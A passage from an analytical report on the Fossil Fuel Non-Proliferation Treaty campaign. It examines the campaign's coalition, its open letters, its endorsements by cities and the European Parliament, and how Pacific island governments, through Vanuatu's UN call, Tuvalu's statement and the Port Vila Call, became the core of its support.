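| Kind of member | Examples | What they could deliver |
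|---|---|---|
| African and Asian groups | Power Shift Africa; Climate Action Network South Asia; Asian Peoples' Movement on Debt and Development | Local campaigners, and a hearing from governments that distrust rich-country activists |
| Indigenous networks | Coordinating body of Amazon Indigenous organisations; Indigenous Environmental Network | Testimony from people living beside oil fields and pipelines |
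| Pacific churches | Rev. James Bhagwan, Pacific Conference of Churches (named co-chair in 2024) | Congregations and political contacts across the islands |
| Financial analysts | Mark Campanale, Carbon Tracker | Production data, and arguments that investors understand |
| Lawyers | Center for International Environmental Law; Blue Ocean Law | Treaty options, and advice to governments with few lawyers |
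| Academics | Peter Newell; Carlos Larrea | Research, and contacts for scientists' letters |
| Health campaigners | Global Climate and Health Alliance | A route to doctors' and nurses' associations |
| Youth activists | Members of the Alliance of Non-Governmental Radical Youth | Protests, and a link to the school strikes |

Some members clearly played the roles the table suggests. The regional groups supplied staff, Newell co-wrote the legal briefings, and Carbon Tracker helped build the campaign's database. Carbon Tracker also lent Richard Folland, a former British diplomat, to lead the campaign's political work in Europe.

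The African, Asian and Latin American members matter because the campaign began as a proposal by two British writers, run by a Canadian with philanthropic money. Poorer producer states could easily dismiss it as rich-country activists telling them to stay poor. Mohamed Adow, who founded Power Shift Africa, could answer them as someone campaigning from the same position. He welcomed Naidoo's appointment as a way to amplify Africa's voice. Even so, British and North American groups supplied more names on the 2025 list than African, Asian and Latin American groups did.

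Bhagwan was no longer on that list a little over a year after his appointment as co-chair. Most of the bloc's governments were by then from the Pacific, but the committee's clearest remaining link to the region was Fleur Ramsay of Blue Ocean Law, a firm based in Guam.

No trade union appears on the list either. A treaty that promises a just transition for miners and oil workers will need their support, and a union could have told the committee which promises its members would believe. The list also includes no organisation from China, Russia or the Gulf. Among the largest producing countries, the campaign's strongest connections are in the United States and Canada.

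### Laureates, then scientists

The campaign timed its first large letter for President Biden's online climate summit of forty leaders. On 21 April 2021, just before the summit, the Dalai Lama and 100 other Nobel laureates urged governments to keep fossil fuels in the ground. The signatories included winners from all six prize fields. They brought fame and moral authority, but few were experts on energy or climate.

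The second letter came from scientists and academics. On 13 September 2021, the day before the UN General Assembly opened, 2,185 of them from 81 countries called on governments to "adopt and implement" a treaty "as a matter of urgency", according to Common Dreams. They went beyond the laureates' moral appeal by arguing that fossil fuel production would have to fall by at least 6% a year until 2030 to hold warming to 1.5°C, while the industry planned to increase it by 2% a year. Otherwise they made the campaign's usual case for limiting supply, with richer countries going first.

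The letter stayed open for signatures until COP26 began at the end of October, and the campaign later counted more than 3,000 academic supporters. Parents followed with their own letter in May 2022, according to Common Dreams (2022). Berman, a mother of two, spoke for the campaign.

### What the Vatican figures and the WHO endorsed

Senior Vatican figures spoke in favour of the proposal in July 2022. The campaign counts "a Vatican Cardinal" and thousands of religious institutions among its supporters, in a list repeated in Earth Island Institute's *The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*. That wording rightly avoids overstating the Vatican's support. A cardinal's words carry weight with Catholics, including those in poor countries that produce oil, but they do not commit the Holy See, which can join treaties in its own right.

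The campaign is less careful about the World Health Organization (WHO), which joined nearly 200 other health bodies in calling for a treaty in September 2022. The campaign's list of supporters names the WHO but doesn't explain that the agency can express a view on a health threat without its member states voting to negotiate a treaty. Readers could take the listing to mean that those states, which include Saudi Arabia and Russia, want a fossil fuel treaty.

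The endorsement was still useful because it came from a UN agency instead of an activist group, and it let the campaign talk about asthma and heart disease as well as temperatures in 2050. Health arguments can also reach governments that care more about polluted cities than about the climate.

The campaign's health figures need checking. The scientists' letter cited a study that attributed almost one in five deaths worldwide in 2018 to air pollution from fossil fuels, and the campaign's FAQ gives both one in five and one in four. About 57 million people die each year, so even the lower figure implies around ten million deaths. The WHO, the campaign's most important health supporter, estimates that outdoor air pollution from all sources causes about 4.2 million early deaths a year.

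### Why would a campaign pay for a database?

The campaign also backed the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels, a public database of current and planned production and the emissions it would cause. Carbon Tracker, which studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, built it with Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks energy projects. Newell and Simms had said in 2019 that negotiations should begin with such an inventory.

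The argument builds on Berman's point about the last barrel. A country that hands back drilling licences will want its rivals to do the same and will want to check that they have. Campanale told Trellis in 2020 that "everyone has to agree to lose", and that this requires all producers to be open with one another.

Campanale compared this to the nuclear powers agreeing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to cut their missiles and admit inspectors. But Washington and Moscow did that in separate treaties with each other. Those treaties are a more useful comparison for the campaign, because each side counted the other's weapons before and after the cuts.

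Campaigners can use a registry even if no treaty follows, for example to show how much carbon a proposed oil field would release.

The registry is still a prototype. Researchers outside government compiled it, not the energy ministries Newell and Simms had in mind, so a producer state can dispute or ignore its figures. The campaign acknowledges that no complete, government-verified database exists and hopes countries will eventually take this one over. It also runs a searchable tracker of policies that already limit production, much like the second register in the 2019 paper.

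### Did the signatures change anything?

Signing an open letter takes almost no effort, and governments can ignore one with few consequences. Biden approved the record offshore lease sale in November 2021, seven months after the laureates wrote to the leaders at his summit. Production plans also barely changed. Berman put them at 120% above a 1.5°C path in 2020 and about 110% above it three years later.

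The campaign defends endorsements as a beginning. Pike told the Windward Fund that an endorsement starts "a journey", and the campaign compares its city motions to the nuclear-free zones of the 1970s and 1980s, which it concedes were "largely symbolic" but believes helped the wider movement. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative states on its endorsements page that the purpose of signing is to show officials that the public wants change.

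The order of events is the strongest evidence that the letters helped. No national government had called for a treaty when the laureates and scientists signed, and two had done so by the end of 2022. Ed Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, also endorsed the treaty at that year's climate talks in Egypt, according to Cunningham. But Pacific leaders had asked for a moratorium in 2015 and considered a treaty in 2016, so the first governments to join hardly needed the laureates to give them the idea. The letters may have made it easier for those governments to expect that others would join them.

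There is better evidence that the lists helped the campaign present itself. The Windward Fund, Earth Island and Minderoo all cite the number of supporters when they describe the initiative, and the first two also name the WHO. A foundation considering whether to fund an unfamiliar idea, or a foreign ministry considering whether to take a meeting, can see that serious institutions have backed it. The large grants of 2023 and 2024 came after the letters, although by then the first governments had also backed the campaign.

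In September 2021 the campaign had about 132,000 individual supporters and 700 organisations. By November 2026 it had roughly eight times as many individuals and six times as many organisations, but signatures alone had not won it a negotiating mandate. In September 2026 it invited supporters to the first of a series of online assemblies, where they would agree on demands to put to governments before the 2027 conference. According to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Global Assembly*, winning a mandate would take a movement "that is organised and united".

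## What did cities and parliaments endorse, and did it matter?

City councils were the first public authorities to back a fossil fuel treaty, nearly two years before any national government did. Most endorsed the idea, wrote to their national government and restated older climate goals. The European Parliament added half a sentence of encouragement in 2022. Few of these bodies decide who may drill, so their endorsements matter mainly if they change the decisions of those who do. In Canada, California and several European capitals, there is little sign that this happened.

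### Vancouver, October 2020

Adriane Carr, a Vancouver councillor, submitted the first motion for the council meeting of 6 October 2020, eleven days after the campaign's launch. The campaign already had support among Vancouver politicians. Gregor Robertson, a former mayor, had spoken at the launch, and Andrea Reimer, a former councillor, has sat on the campaign's steering committee. Carr complained in the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Vancouver First City in the World to Endorse the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation* that the city was cutting its emissions while oil and gas expansion drove up Canada's.

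Carr (2020), in *Endorsement of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*, gave thirteen reasons before reaching any decision. Several were the campaign's usual points about the Paris Agreement and planned production. Her line on wealthy producers' duty to go first repeated the Lofoten Declaration word for word.

She then proposed four decisions:

- The city would endorse the call for a treaty.
- The mayor would write to Canada's prime minister and British Columbia's premier, urging both governments to support the initiative.
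- City staff would consider ways to reduce fossil fuel supply within Vancouver's own powers, such as helping petrol stations and the gas network switch to low-carbon energy.
- The city would reaffirm its commitment to the Paris goals.

Only the third decision dealt with something Vancouver controlled, and staff just had to consider it. Even in that decision, "supply" meant selling and piping fuel to residents, not extracting it.

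The council referred Carr's motion to a standing committee. Vancouver City Council's *Report to Council* (2020) shows that the committee heard three speakers on 15 October, all in favour, and carried the motion unanimously. The vote was formally a recommendation to the council, but the mayor and all ten councillors sit on both bodies, and the campaign announced it as the city's endorsement.

Neither of the governments that Vancouver addressed changed course. The federal government had bought the Trans Mountain oil pipeline in 2018, and an expansion that nearly tripled the pipeline's capacity opened in May 2024. British Columbia's first large gas export terminal shipped its first cargo in June 2025. Robertson joined the federal cabinet that year, and in November the federal government signed an agreement with Alberta supporting another oil pipeline to the Pacific coast.

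In July 2024, a later Vancouver council voted to allow gas heating in new homes again, but a tied vote that November stopped the change.

The motion had more success in neighbouring municipalities. By January 2022, New Westminster, the District of North Vancouver and West Vancouver had passed their own motions, and Burnaby became the fifth municipality in the province to do so, according to the City of Burnaby (2022). The Trans Mountain pipeline ends in Burnaby, so the federal government finished it in a city that had formally asked for an end to fossil fuel expansion. In West Vancouver, one councillor voted against the motion. Some of those in favour admitted that it was symbolic but hoped it would lead to something more tangible, according to North Shore News' *West Van becomes latest to endorse global Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

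### From Toronto to Kolkata

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative dates the endorsements by Barcelona and Los Angeles to January 2021. Two months later, Resource Works (2021), a group that promotes British Columbia's resource industries, counted only two local governments worldwide, Vancouver and one in Britain. Either Resource Works missed some or the two groups counted different acts.

Toronto followed in July 2021. The vote was 22 to 2, according to the blog post *Toronto Endorses Call for Fossil Non-Proliferation Treaty, Passes New Sustainable Buildings Measures*. Toronto's decision went further than Vancouver's by asking the federal government to negotiate a treaty, not just support the initiative (Toronto City Council, 2021). But it was weaker in that it gave staff no instruction about fuel supply within the city, so the city's only new task was to send a letter.

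Both councils closed by reaffirming the Paris goals in nearly identical words, which suggests that they worked from a common template. A paper from South Dublin County Council in Ireland also uses campaign language, repeating the claim that nuclear-free cities played "a critical role" in winning the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and that councils can do the same for fossil fuels. Ready-made wording helps a small campaign spread quickly, because a sympathetic councillor needs only an agenda slot and a majority. It also makes the number of motions a poor measure of how many councils thought the matter through independently.

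The nuclear precedent is weaker than the campaign implies. Manchester declared itself nuclear-free in 1980, but Britain still has nuclear weapons and has never signed the 2017 treaty banning them.

Sydney, Lima, Paris, London and Copenhagen have also endorsed the fossil fuel treaty. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Cities & Subnational Leaders* also lists Kolkata in India, Makati in the Philippines, Lilongwe in Malawi, Freetown in Sierra Leone and Tirana in Albania. The campaign's supporters also include the Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, and the US states of Hawaii and California. California is the only one of these three with a large oil industry.

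The campaign's totals up to early 2026 differ mainly because they come from different dates.

| When | Count | What the campaign said it was counting |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 69 | Cities |
| 2025, when the bloc had sixteen members | Over 120 | Cities and subnational governments |
| Undated, probably late 2025 | 143 | Cities and subnational governments |
| February 2026 | Nearly 150 | Cities |

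These totals do not show how many councils voted. The campaign's list of 143 uses "leaders" in its heading and "governments" in its text, and does not separate formal motions from declarations that a mayor signed. The difference matters because a council vote puts both supporters and opponents on record, and residents can speak beforehand, while a mayor can sign alone. The list also counts every place equally, so Menjez, a village in northern Lebanon, adds as much to the total as Kolkata, a city of more than four million.

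Broader statements about fossil fuels do not belong in the total, because a city can support a transition away from fossil fuels without wanting a new treaty. In July 2026, for example, ICLEI, a network that works with more than 2,500 local and regional governments, committed itself to supporting a rapid and just transition (ICLEI, 2026).

### Legislators who signed, and a parliament that voted

The Philippine senator Risa Hontiveros started a separate letter for individual legislators, the Parliamentarians' Call for a Fossil Fuel Free Future. About 170 legislators had signed it by February 2022. That October, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *The European Parliament Calls on Nation-States to Develop a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation* gave the total as both "460+" and "close to 500", from more than sixty countries. That was about 1% of the world's more than 40,000 members of national parliaments.

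The signatories asked for "new international commitments and treaties" to complement the Paris Agreement, which could include a fossil fuel treaty but does not specifically demand one. A signature also commits only the legislator who signs, and their parliament can still vote the other way.

On 20 October 2022 the European Parliament adopted a resolution with its demands for COP27, which was due the following month. Paragraph 49 of the resolution, *UN Climate Change Conference 2022 in Sharm-el-Sheikh, Egypt (COP27)* (2022), is mainly about subsidies. In it, the Parliament called on the European Commission and all member states to end fossil fuel subsidies by 2025, and encouraged "other Parties" to do the same and "to work on developing a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty".

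The phrase "other Parties" most naturally means countries outside the EU. Paragraph 60 supports that reading, because there the European Parliament called on "all Member States and other Parties" to join the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, a group of governments that want to end oil and gas production. The treaty clause leaves out the member states, so Common Dreams (2022) was wrong to report that the Parliament was encouraging the nations represented in it.

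Common Dreams also reported that the resolution passed by 450 votes to 119, but those figures match a separate vote on part of one paragraph. The European Parliament's press release, *MEPs to G20*, states that members adopted the whole text by show of hands, which produces no count. Parltrack's *Resolution on the 2022 UN Climate Change Conference in Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt* (2022), from an independent database of the Parliament's work, lists 450 in favour, 119 against and 16 abstentions on the fifth part of paragraph 45 of the draft. That part was almost certainly the treaty clause, since amendments added paragraphs ahead of it, which would have raised its paragraph number in the final text.

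The fourth part of the same paragraph passed by only 300 to 246. If the parts follow the order of the text, this was probably the demand to end subsidies by 2025. If so, members were much more willing to encourage a treaty elsewhere than to set a deadline for their own governments.

A year earlier, the Parliament had rejected a call for a treaty by 510 votes to 168, according to Common Dreams. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the meantime helps to explain the reversal, because it made dependence on imported fuel look dangerous. The way the resolution was negotiated probably helped too. Pär Holmgren, the Swedish Green who proposed the clause, was one of five members from different political groups who led work on the resolution. He called the clause one of the "essential wins" of their negotiations. By the time the Parliament voted, the clause was part of a package that the largest groups had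 helped to write.

Holmgren's clause is the clearest case of the parliamentarians' letter leading to further action, since the campaign credits legislators who signed the letter with proposing the clause.

The resolution binds neither the EU nor its member states. The Parliament cannot open treaty negotiations, but the EU would need its consent to join a finished treaty. Marie Toussaint, a French MEP, said that the Commission and member states now had to hear the call. José Ramos-Horta, the president of Timor-Leste, which depends on oil and gas revenue, asked European governments to "follow suit".

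### Did anyone with power over drilling act differently?

Most endorsing cities, including Toronto, have no oil wells to close. In Canada, the provinces license most drilling, and the federal government approves pipelines that cross provincial borders. Resource Works took the objection further and accused the campaigners of choosing an easy target. It noted that British Columbia gets more than 95% of its electricity from renewable sources, while the campaign listed a phone number in Indiana, a state that ran largely on fossil fuels and where no city had endorsed the treaty.

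That argument confuses burning fuel with extracting it. British Columbia can run on hydroelectric dams and still drill for gas to sell abroad. But Resource Works has a point about jobs. Vancouver's councillors could vote for the treaty without putting many of their own voters out of work.

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative answers that local governments influence the people who do hold the power by sending "a strong signal to higher levels of government". A related argument is that national politicians take less of a risk in backing an idea that their country's largest cities already support. Both claims are plausible, but if they are right, some higher government should eventually act.

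Los Angeles is a direct test of whether endorsement mattered, because it has more than 5,000 oil and gas wells within its limits, many of them idle. In December 2022, almost two years after its endorsement, the city council voted to ban new wells and close existing ones over twenty years. A judge struck down the ordinance in 2024 because state law took precedence, and the state legislature then changed the law to let local governments set such limits. The campaign hopes for this sort of action, but residents living beside the wells had been pressing for it, mostly over health, since long before the campaign existed. The council probably passed both the endorsement and the ban because it already wanted to restrict drilling.

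California's record is less favourable to the campaign. In 2023 the state legislature passed a resolution calling for a treaty to stop the expansion of fossil fuel production, but it changed no state law. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered an end to new fracking permits two years earlier, so the resolution did not cause that decision. After refineries announced closures, legislators began to worry about petrol prices. In September 2025 they passed a law that cleared the way for up to 2,000 new wells a year in Kern County, the centre of the state's oil industry, and Newsom signed it.

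The endorsements have had no visible effect in Washington. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative now presents California, Hawaii, Los Angeles and Philadelphia as opponents of President Trump's fossil fuel policies. They may be useful as opposition, but Trump wants more drilling, so their endorsements are not giving him political cover to restrict it.

European capitals have also not persuaded their governments to support the treaty. When Reykjavík endorsed it in February 2026, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *As the Arctic heats up at an increasingly alarming rate* (2026) listed London, Copenhagen and Paris among the cities urging national governments to support it. France banned new exploration permits in 2017 and Denmark ended new licensing rounds in December 2020, both before their capitals endorsed the treaty.

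The effect in Britain is less clear. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised not to license new oil and gas fields, which would meet part of the treaty's first aim. But Just Stop Oil had been blocking roads over that demand since 2022, and its protests are more likely to have influenced the promise than London's support for a treaty.

India has ignored Kolkata's endorsement. The country's coal output passed a billion tonnes for the first time in the financial year that ended in March 2025. Coal India, the state-controlled company that mines more coal than any other in the world, has its headquarters in Kolkata.

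The endorsements brought some smaller benefits. Vancouver's vote got the new campaign news coverage within weeks of its launch, though largely from local and sympathetic outlets. The Vancouver and Toronto motions committed no money to the campaign, but funders later cited the number of supporting cities. Ramos-Horta, who had already called for a treaty, could point to the European Parliament's endorsement when he pressed richer countries to do the same.

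Subnational governments have also gained some access to the diplomacy. They have helped draft demands alongside national governments, which matters more than sending another letter to a prime minister. In March 2026, officials met in Chantilly, France, before the first Santa Marta conference. Afterwards, 19 national and subnational governments jointly called for an end to new fossil fuel projects and for a fund to support the transition, according to Down To Earth's *19 governments call for fossil fuel phase-out roadmap, global finance push*.

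City endorsements do not seem to have drawn national governments into the bloc. In November 2025, five years after Vancouver's vote, the bloc had eighteen members, most of them Pacific island states. Canada, the United States, Britain, France, Spain, Australia, Peru and India, which have the best-known endorsing cities, had not joined.

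## How did Pacific island states become the core of the coalition?

Pacific governments were the first to call for a fossil fuel treaty, and three years later they still made up most of the countries backing one. Vanuatu's president made the call in September 2022, and Tuvalu's prime minister repeated it that November. In March 2023, ministers and officials from six island countries included it in a joint statement, the Port Vila Call. They then took the statement to the region's main political body, which includes Australia, but it adopted weaker wording that did not call for a treaty.

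### Vanuatu at the General Assembly

President Nikenike Vurobaravu called for "the development of a fossil-fuel non-proliferation treaty" in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2022. The treaty would "phase down coal, oil and gas production" in line with the 1.5°C limit and support the workers, communities and countries that depend on those fuels. The proposal takes up one sentence of a long speech in the official transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly Seventy-seventh session, 10th plenary meeting* (2022).

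"Phase down" is milder than what the campaign wanted, because it allows production to continue at a lower level. Governments had agreed to the same wording for coal at COP26 the year before. Vurobaravu also did not ask for a halt to new projects, the treaty's first pillar. Yet the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's press release, *Vanuatu makes historic call for treaty to end the fossil fuel era* (2022), said Vanuatu wanted a mechanism to stop all new projects. The release also joined his lines about human rights and frightened young people directly to the treaty sentence, omitting what he had said in between.

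Most of what it left out was about a different legal project. Vanuatu wanted the Assembly to ask the World Court what international law requires states to do about climate change, and Vurobaravu especially urged states to vote for this. He also urged them to make ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature, an international crime, and praised a group of small island states that was seeking an opinion from the law of the sea tribunal. Later in the speech he asked for cheaper loans for small islands and objected to a "colonial claim" on two islets that both Vanuatu and France claim.

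The treaty first entered diplomacy as one item on a list, which probably made it easier to adopt. Vanuatu already had several legal campaigns under way, and adding another required no new domestic law and no money.

The sentence still got the press's attention. The Reuters report from the UN, *'Time is up'* (Psaledakis and Nichols, 2022), opened with Vanuatu's call for a treaty. SBS's *Vanuatu pushes for fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty, urges Australia to join* reported that President Vurobaravu had pressed Australia in particular. In the transcript he mentions Australia only once, when he describes Vanuatu as fortunate to have programmes that let its citizens work there and in New Zealand. SBS's angle may have come from the campaign's release, which presented the speech as a strong message to both countries. The campaign had also arranged for Vurobaravu to launch the call before a larger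 audience the next day, on stage at the Global Citizen Festival in Central Park.

### Tuvalu at COP27

At the UN climate talks in Egypt, Tuvalu's prime minister, Kausea Natano, told delegates in his *National Statement* (Natano, 2022) that Tuvalu had "joined Vanuatu and other Nations" in calling for a treaty. It is unclear which other nations he meant, since the campaign counted only Vanuatu and Tuvalu at the time.

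His reason was different from Vurobaravu's. He wanted the treaty to steer countries' development towards renewable energy and a just transition, and did not mention production limits. Like Vurobaravu, he had other priorities. He asked for a guaranteed fund for loss and damage (climate harm that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to), protection for the sovereignty of states that are losing their land, and faster cuts in methane.

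He also warned that if COP27 made no progress, Tuvalu was "quickly losing faith in this institution". The campaign had been making that argument for two years before a head of government made it at the UN.

Vanuatu endorsed the proposed treaty before COP27, though some accounts date both its endorsement and Tuvalu's to the conference. The UN transcript puts Vurobaravu's call in New York more than six weeks earlier, and Natano himself described Tuvalu as following Vanuatu. Natano spoke on 8 November, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative (2022) and a dated news photograph published by Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2022). The radio station correctly described Tuvalu as the first country to make the call at COP27, and the confusion may have started when others shortened that description.

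### The Port Vila Call

Two category 4 cyclones, Judy and Kevin, and an earthquake hit Vanuatu at the start of March 2023, all within 48 hours, according to 350.org's *Pacific Island nations commit to a Fossil Free Pacific* (2023). The country was still under a state of emergency when it and Tuvalu hosted a ministerial dialogue on leaving fossil fuels in the capital, Port Vila, from 15 to 17 March.

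Seven countries attended and six signed the outcome, according to RNZ's *Port Vila call to phase out fossil fuels* (2023). The signatories were Vanuatu, Tuvalu, Fiji, Tonga, Niue and Solomon Islands. The seventh country was apparently the Marshall Islands, which Islands Business' *Emerging collective call for fossil fuel free Pacific* listed among those present.

"Ministers and officials", not heads of government, signed the *Port Vila Call for a Just Transition* (2023). It opens by blaming the cyclones directly on fossil fuels. Climate scientists are usually more cautious about the cause of a single storm, though warming does make the strongest cyclones more intense and their rain heavier. It then criticizes the producers, declaring that the Pacific would "no longer accept the fossil fuel lie".

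The ministers first asked their own leaders to adopt a declaration through the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body. The declaration would let the Pacific lead an "unqualified" global phase-out of coal, oil and gas production. It was to avoid the qualifiers "unabated" and "inefficient", which governments had accepted at COP26, because producers could use them as loopholes. The ministers also proposed joining the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance and disclosing their own fossil fuel projects and investments, including through the campaign's Global Registry of Fossil Fuels.

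The third clause of that part includes "Calling for" the treaty, under the campaign's full name for it, and "leading the creation of a global alliance to negotiate" it. The treaty is to govern "the end to fossil fuel expansion", an "equitable phase out of fossil fuels" and "a global just transition", which are the campaign's three pillars in the order the campaign lists them. Unlike Vurobaravu's sentence, the clause covers new projects and uses "phase out" instead of "phase down".

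It is unclear whether all six governments endorsed a treaty in the Port Vila Call or whether some still had to. The ministers' list of actions begins with the words "we call for", so read literally, they called for a call for a treaty. Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate minister, seems to have assumed that some governments had yet to endorse one. He said, "Already one country has joined, Tonga, during this ministerial meeting," and hoped that others would follow, according to Islands Business' *Pacific ministers call for fossil fuel free Pacific*. Fiji's assistant foreign minister later dated her government's commitment to UN talks in Bonn that June. The campaign, however, generally treats all six as having called for a treaty in March. By the ministers' accounts, the Port Vila Call brought in one new government immediately and made it much easier for the others to follow.

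Most of the Call covers other matters, including electric vehicles, low-carbon shipping, electricity grid upgrades and a regional centre for renewable energy. The ministers wanted "billions of USD" for the transition, mainly as grants, and easier access to existing climate funds. They also backed the request to the World Court, the islands' case at the tribunal on the law of the sea, stronger laws against ecocide, and a levy on shipping emissions that would pay affected Pacific communities.

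To carry all this out, they agreed to create a Pacific energy commissioner, with a regional taskforce, "funded by allies to a fossil fuel free world", but did not name the allies.

### What the Pacific Islands Forum accepted

The Pacific Islands Forum has eighteen members, including Australia, one of the world's largest exporters of coal and gas, and Papua New Guinea, which exports gas. *Pacific Islands Forum 2023* (Newton Cain, 2023) traces the Forum's creation in 1971 to Pacific leaders' frustration with colonial powers making the region's decisions. But Australia and New Zealand joined at the start, and in 2015 they kept a joint 1.5°C target out of the Forum's position for the Paris climate talks.

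Supporters of the Port Vila Call spent the next eight months taking it through lower-level meetings. Henry Puna, the Forum's secretary general, had attended the dialogue in Port Vila, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. In August the Forum's economic ministers "welcomed" the Call, a cautious term in diplomacy, and asked leaders to consider a formal declaration, the campaign reported in Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Pacific Economic Ministers Welcome the Port Vila Call for a Just Transition* (2023). Two weeks later, a press release reposted as e-mc2.gr's *Melanesian governments back the call for a fossil fuel free Pacific* described the same ministers as calling for endorsement of both the Call and the treaty proposal, a much stronger position than welcoming the Call.

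Leaders of the Melanesian Spearhead Group, a smaller regional bloc, backed the Call later that month. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Melanesian govts endorse call for fossil fuel free Pacific* (2023) lists Papua New Guinea among the group's members, so even a gas exporter supported a fossil fuel free Pacific in general terms. In late October, more than sixty young activists presented Puna with their own demand that every Forum member endorse the Call, according to RNZ (2023).

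Pacific Islands Forum leaders met in the Cook Islands from 6 to 10 November 2023. Vanuatu and Solomon Islands, two of the six governments behind the Call, sent ministers instead of their leaders. The *Forum Communiqué* (2023) includes some of what the six governments had asked for.

| Request in the Port Vila Call | Forum leaders' decision |
|---|---|
| A declaration for a "Fossil Fuel Free Pacific", as soon as possible | Leaders "aspire" to such a Pacific, by a path that is "not immediate" |
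| An unqualified phase-out of coal, oil and gas production | A transition away from these fuels "in our energy systems", with an early peak in consumption |
| A fossil fuel treaty and an alliance to negotiate it | No mention in the climate section |
| Billions of dollars, mainly in grants | A call for "substantially greater levels" of climate finance |
| An energy commissioner, established rapidly | Agreed, but only after a review of the region's institutions |
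| Support for the request to the World Court | Praise for Vanuatu, and encouragement to members to make submissions |

The second row is the most important because the wording changed from production to consumption. Australia can meet the Forum's wording by burning less coal in its own power stations while still exporting coal to Asia. Five weeks later, governments at COP28 also limited their call for a transition away from fossil fuels to "energy systems".

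Forum leaders left out the fossil fuel treaty but supported other treaties in the same document. They backed negotiations on a plastics treaty, encouraged members to sign the new agreement on the high seas and invited the remaining countries to join the region's nuclear-free zone.

The campaign blamed Australia and New Zealand for the changes. Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Australia waters down commitment to Fossil Fuel Free Pacific* (2023) traced "aspire" to a New Zealand cabinet paper from that September. A clause-by-clause memo, Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *52nd Pacific Island Forum Leaders’ Meeting mentioned fossil fuels*, described "in our energy systems" as a last-minute addition that had not come up at any regional ministers' meeting that year. The campaign had an interest in blaming the producers, but its account fits the outcome, since the changes protected fossil fuel exports,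 which benefited only the Forum members that had them. Islands Business' *Forum outcomes cover environment, security and gender* also concluded that the final text gave Australia "an easy out".

I'm not sure the island leaders were only victims here, though.

Lavetanalagi Seru, coordinator of the Pacific Islands Climate Action Network (PICAN), an alliance of campaign groups, criticised "Pacific leaders" as a whole for missing an opportunity. PICAN's *Pacific Civil Society* (2023) complained that those leaders had left fossil fuels largely unaddressed. Phrases such as "not immediate" also suited island governments that still ran their power stations on diesel.

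Australia could offer its neighbours more than a treaty campaign could. During the same meeting, it announced a pact giving Tuvalu's citizens the right to resettle in Australia, along with $16.9 million to reclaim land around the capital, Funafuti. In a memo, the campaign compared this to "a tobacco company opening a cancer clinic" and calculated that the money equalled 0.15% of Australia's annual subsidies and tax breaks for fossil fuels. Tuvalu, a country of about 11,000 people, had strong reasons not to let the whole meeting fail over a clause on coal exports. There is no evidence that it kept quiet in exchange for the pact, and it has continued to push for the treaty.

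The islands had some leverage because Australia wanted to host COP31 with their support. Joe Moeono-Kolio, the campaign's chief adviser in the Pacific, warned that Australia could lose this "seal of approval" if it kept listening to coal and gas lobbyists. In November 2023, the islands gained very little on fossil fuel production from that threat.

### The Naiuli Declaration and the churches

Three months after the Forum meeting, Pacific campaign groups, churches, youth groups and Indigenous representatives met in Nadi, Fiji, and issued *The Naiuli Declaration for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*, dated 23 February 2024. The declaration makes the treaty its first demand, whereas the Port Vila Call had listed it among dozens of others. It asks Pacific governments that had not endorsed a treaty to do so "immediately" and calls for an "unequivocal commitment" to a fossil fuel free Pacific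 by COP30, apparently in reply to the Forum's "aspire".

They also demanded that finance for the transition not deepen the region's debt or its dependence on aid, and that governments reject technological "false solutions" that keep the fossil fuel industry running. One paragraph refers to the Paris conference as seven years earlier, though more than eight had passed, so the drafters probably reused part of an older text.

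The churches gave the declaration much of its language. Its signatories "covenanted" to speak as *wansolwara*, a Melanesian pidgin term for people who share one ocean. Archbishop Peter Loy Chong of Suva blessed the handover to Fiji's government and accused Australia of "spreading its tentacles" to influence how the region thinks about coal, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Pacific Civil Society launches Naiuli Declaration for a Fossil Fuel Treaty* (2024). Rev. James Bhagwan, general secretary of the Pacific Conference of Churches, called the proposed treaty "a covenant for governments, for communities, and for creation".

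That kind of support is valuable in countries where most people are Christian and a church may be the only organisation present on every inhabited island. Churches could also criticise rich countries in ways that a finance minister negotiating aid could not. Sojourners' *Pacific Island Churches Fight for a Future Without Fossil Fuels* reports that churches likened climate finance from the largest polluters to "blood money".

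But the declaration is weaker evidence of independent demand than it might appear. Bhagwan sat on the campaign's steering committee at the time, and the campaign published the text and handled the press. The public launch was in Melbourne on 6 March, at a summit run by Global Citizen, which had also organised the festival where Vanuatu launched its call. The launch also came after governments had begun to back the campaign, which by then counted twelve of them as supporters, including nine Pacific island states.

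### Did campaigners lead the governments?

Some activists have described the governments as responding to civil society. After Vurobaravu's speech, the Samoan campaigner Brianna Fruean said that Vanuatu's leaders had "heard the call from our youth". Archbishop Chong credited civil society with "coming up with the main narrative" on fossil fuels. A critic could say this shows small governments signing a policy written by a foundation-funded campaign.

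Lenora Qereqeretabua, Fiji's assistant foreign minister, gave the governments' view of who led the effort when she accepted the Naiuli Declaration. "While our political leaders spearhead our collective efforts," she said, civil society had played a "crucial role", and the two now spoke with one voice. She was being courteous to her hosts, but she still gave politicians the leading role.

The texts support parts of both accounts. Somebody who knew the campaign well must have written the treaty clause of the Port Vila Call, because it closely follows the three pillars and mentions the campaign's registry, which few outsiders would have thought to include. The ministers acknowledged meeting with "regional and international experts and civil society". Yet the Call's long passages on shipping levies, electric vehicles and regional energy agencies have little to do with the campaign, and look like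 the work of officials or technical advisers. The document lists neither its drafters nor the meeting's funders.

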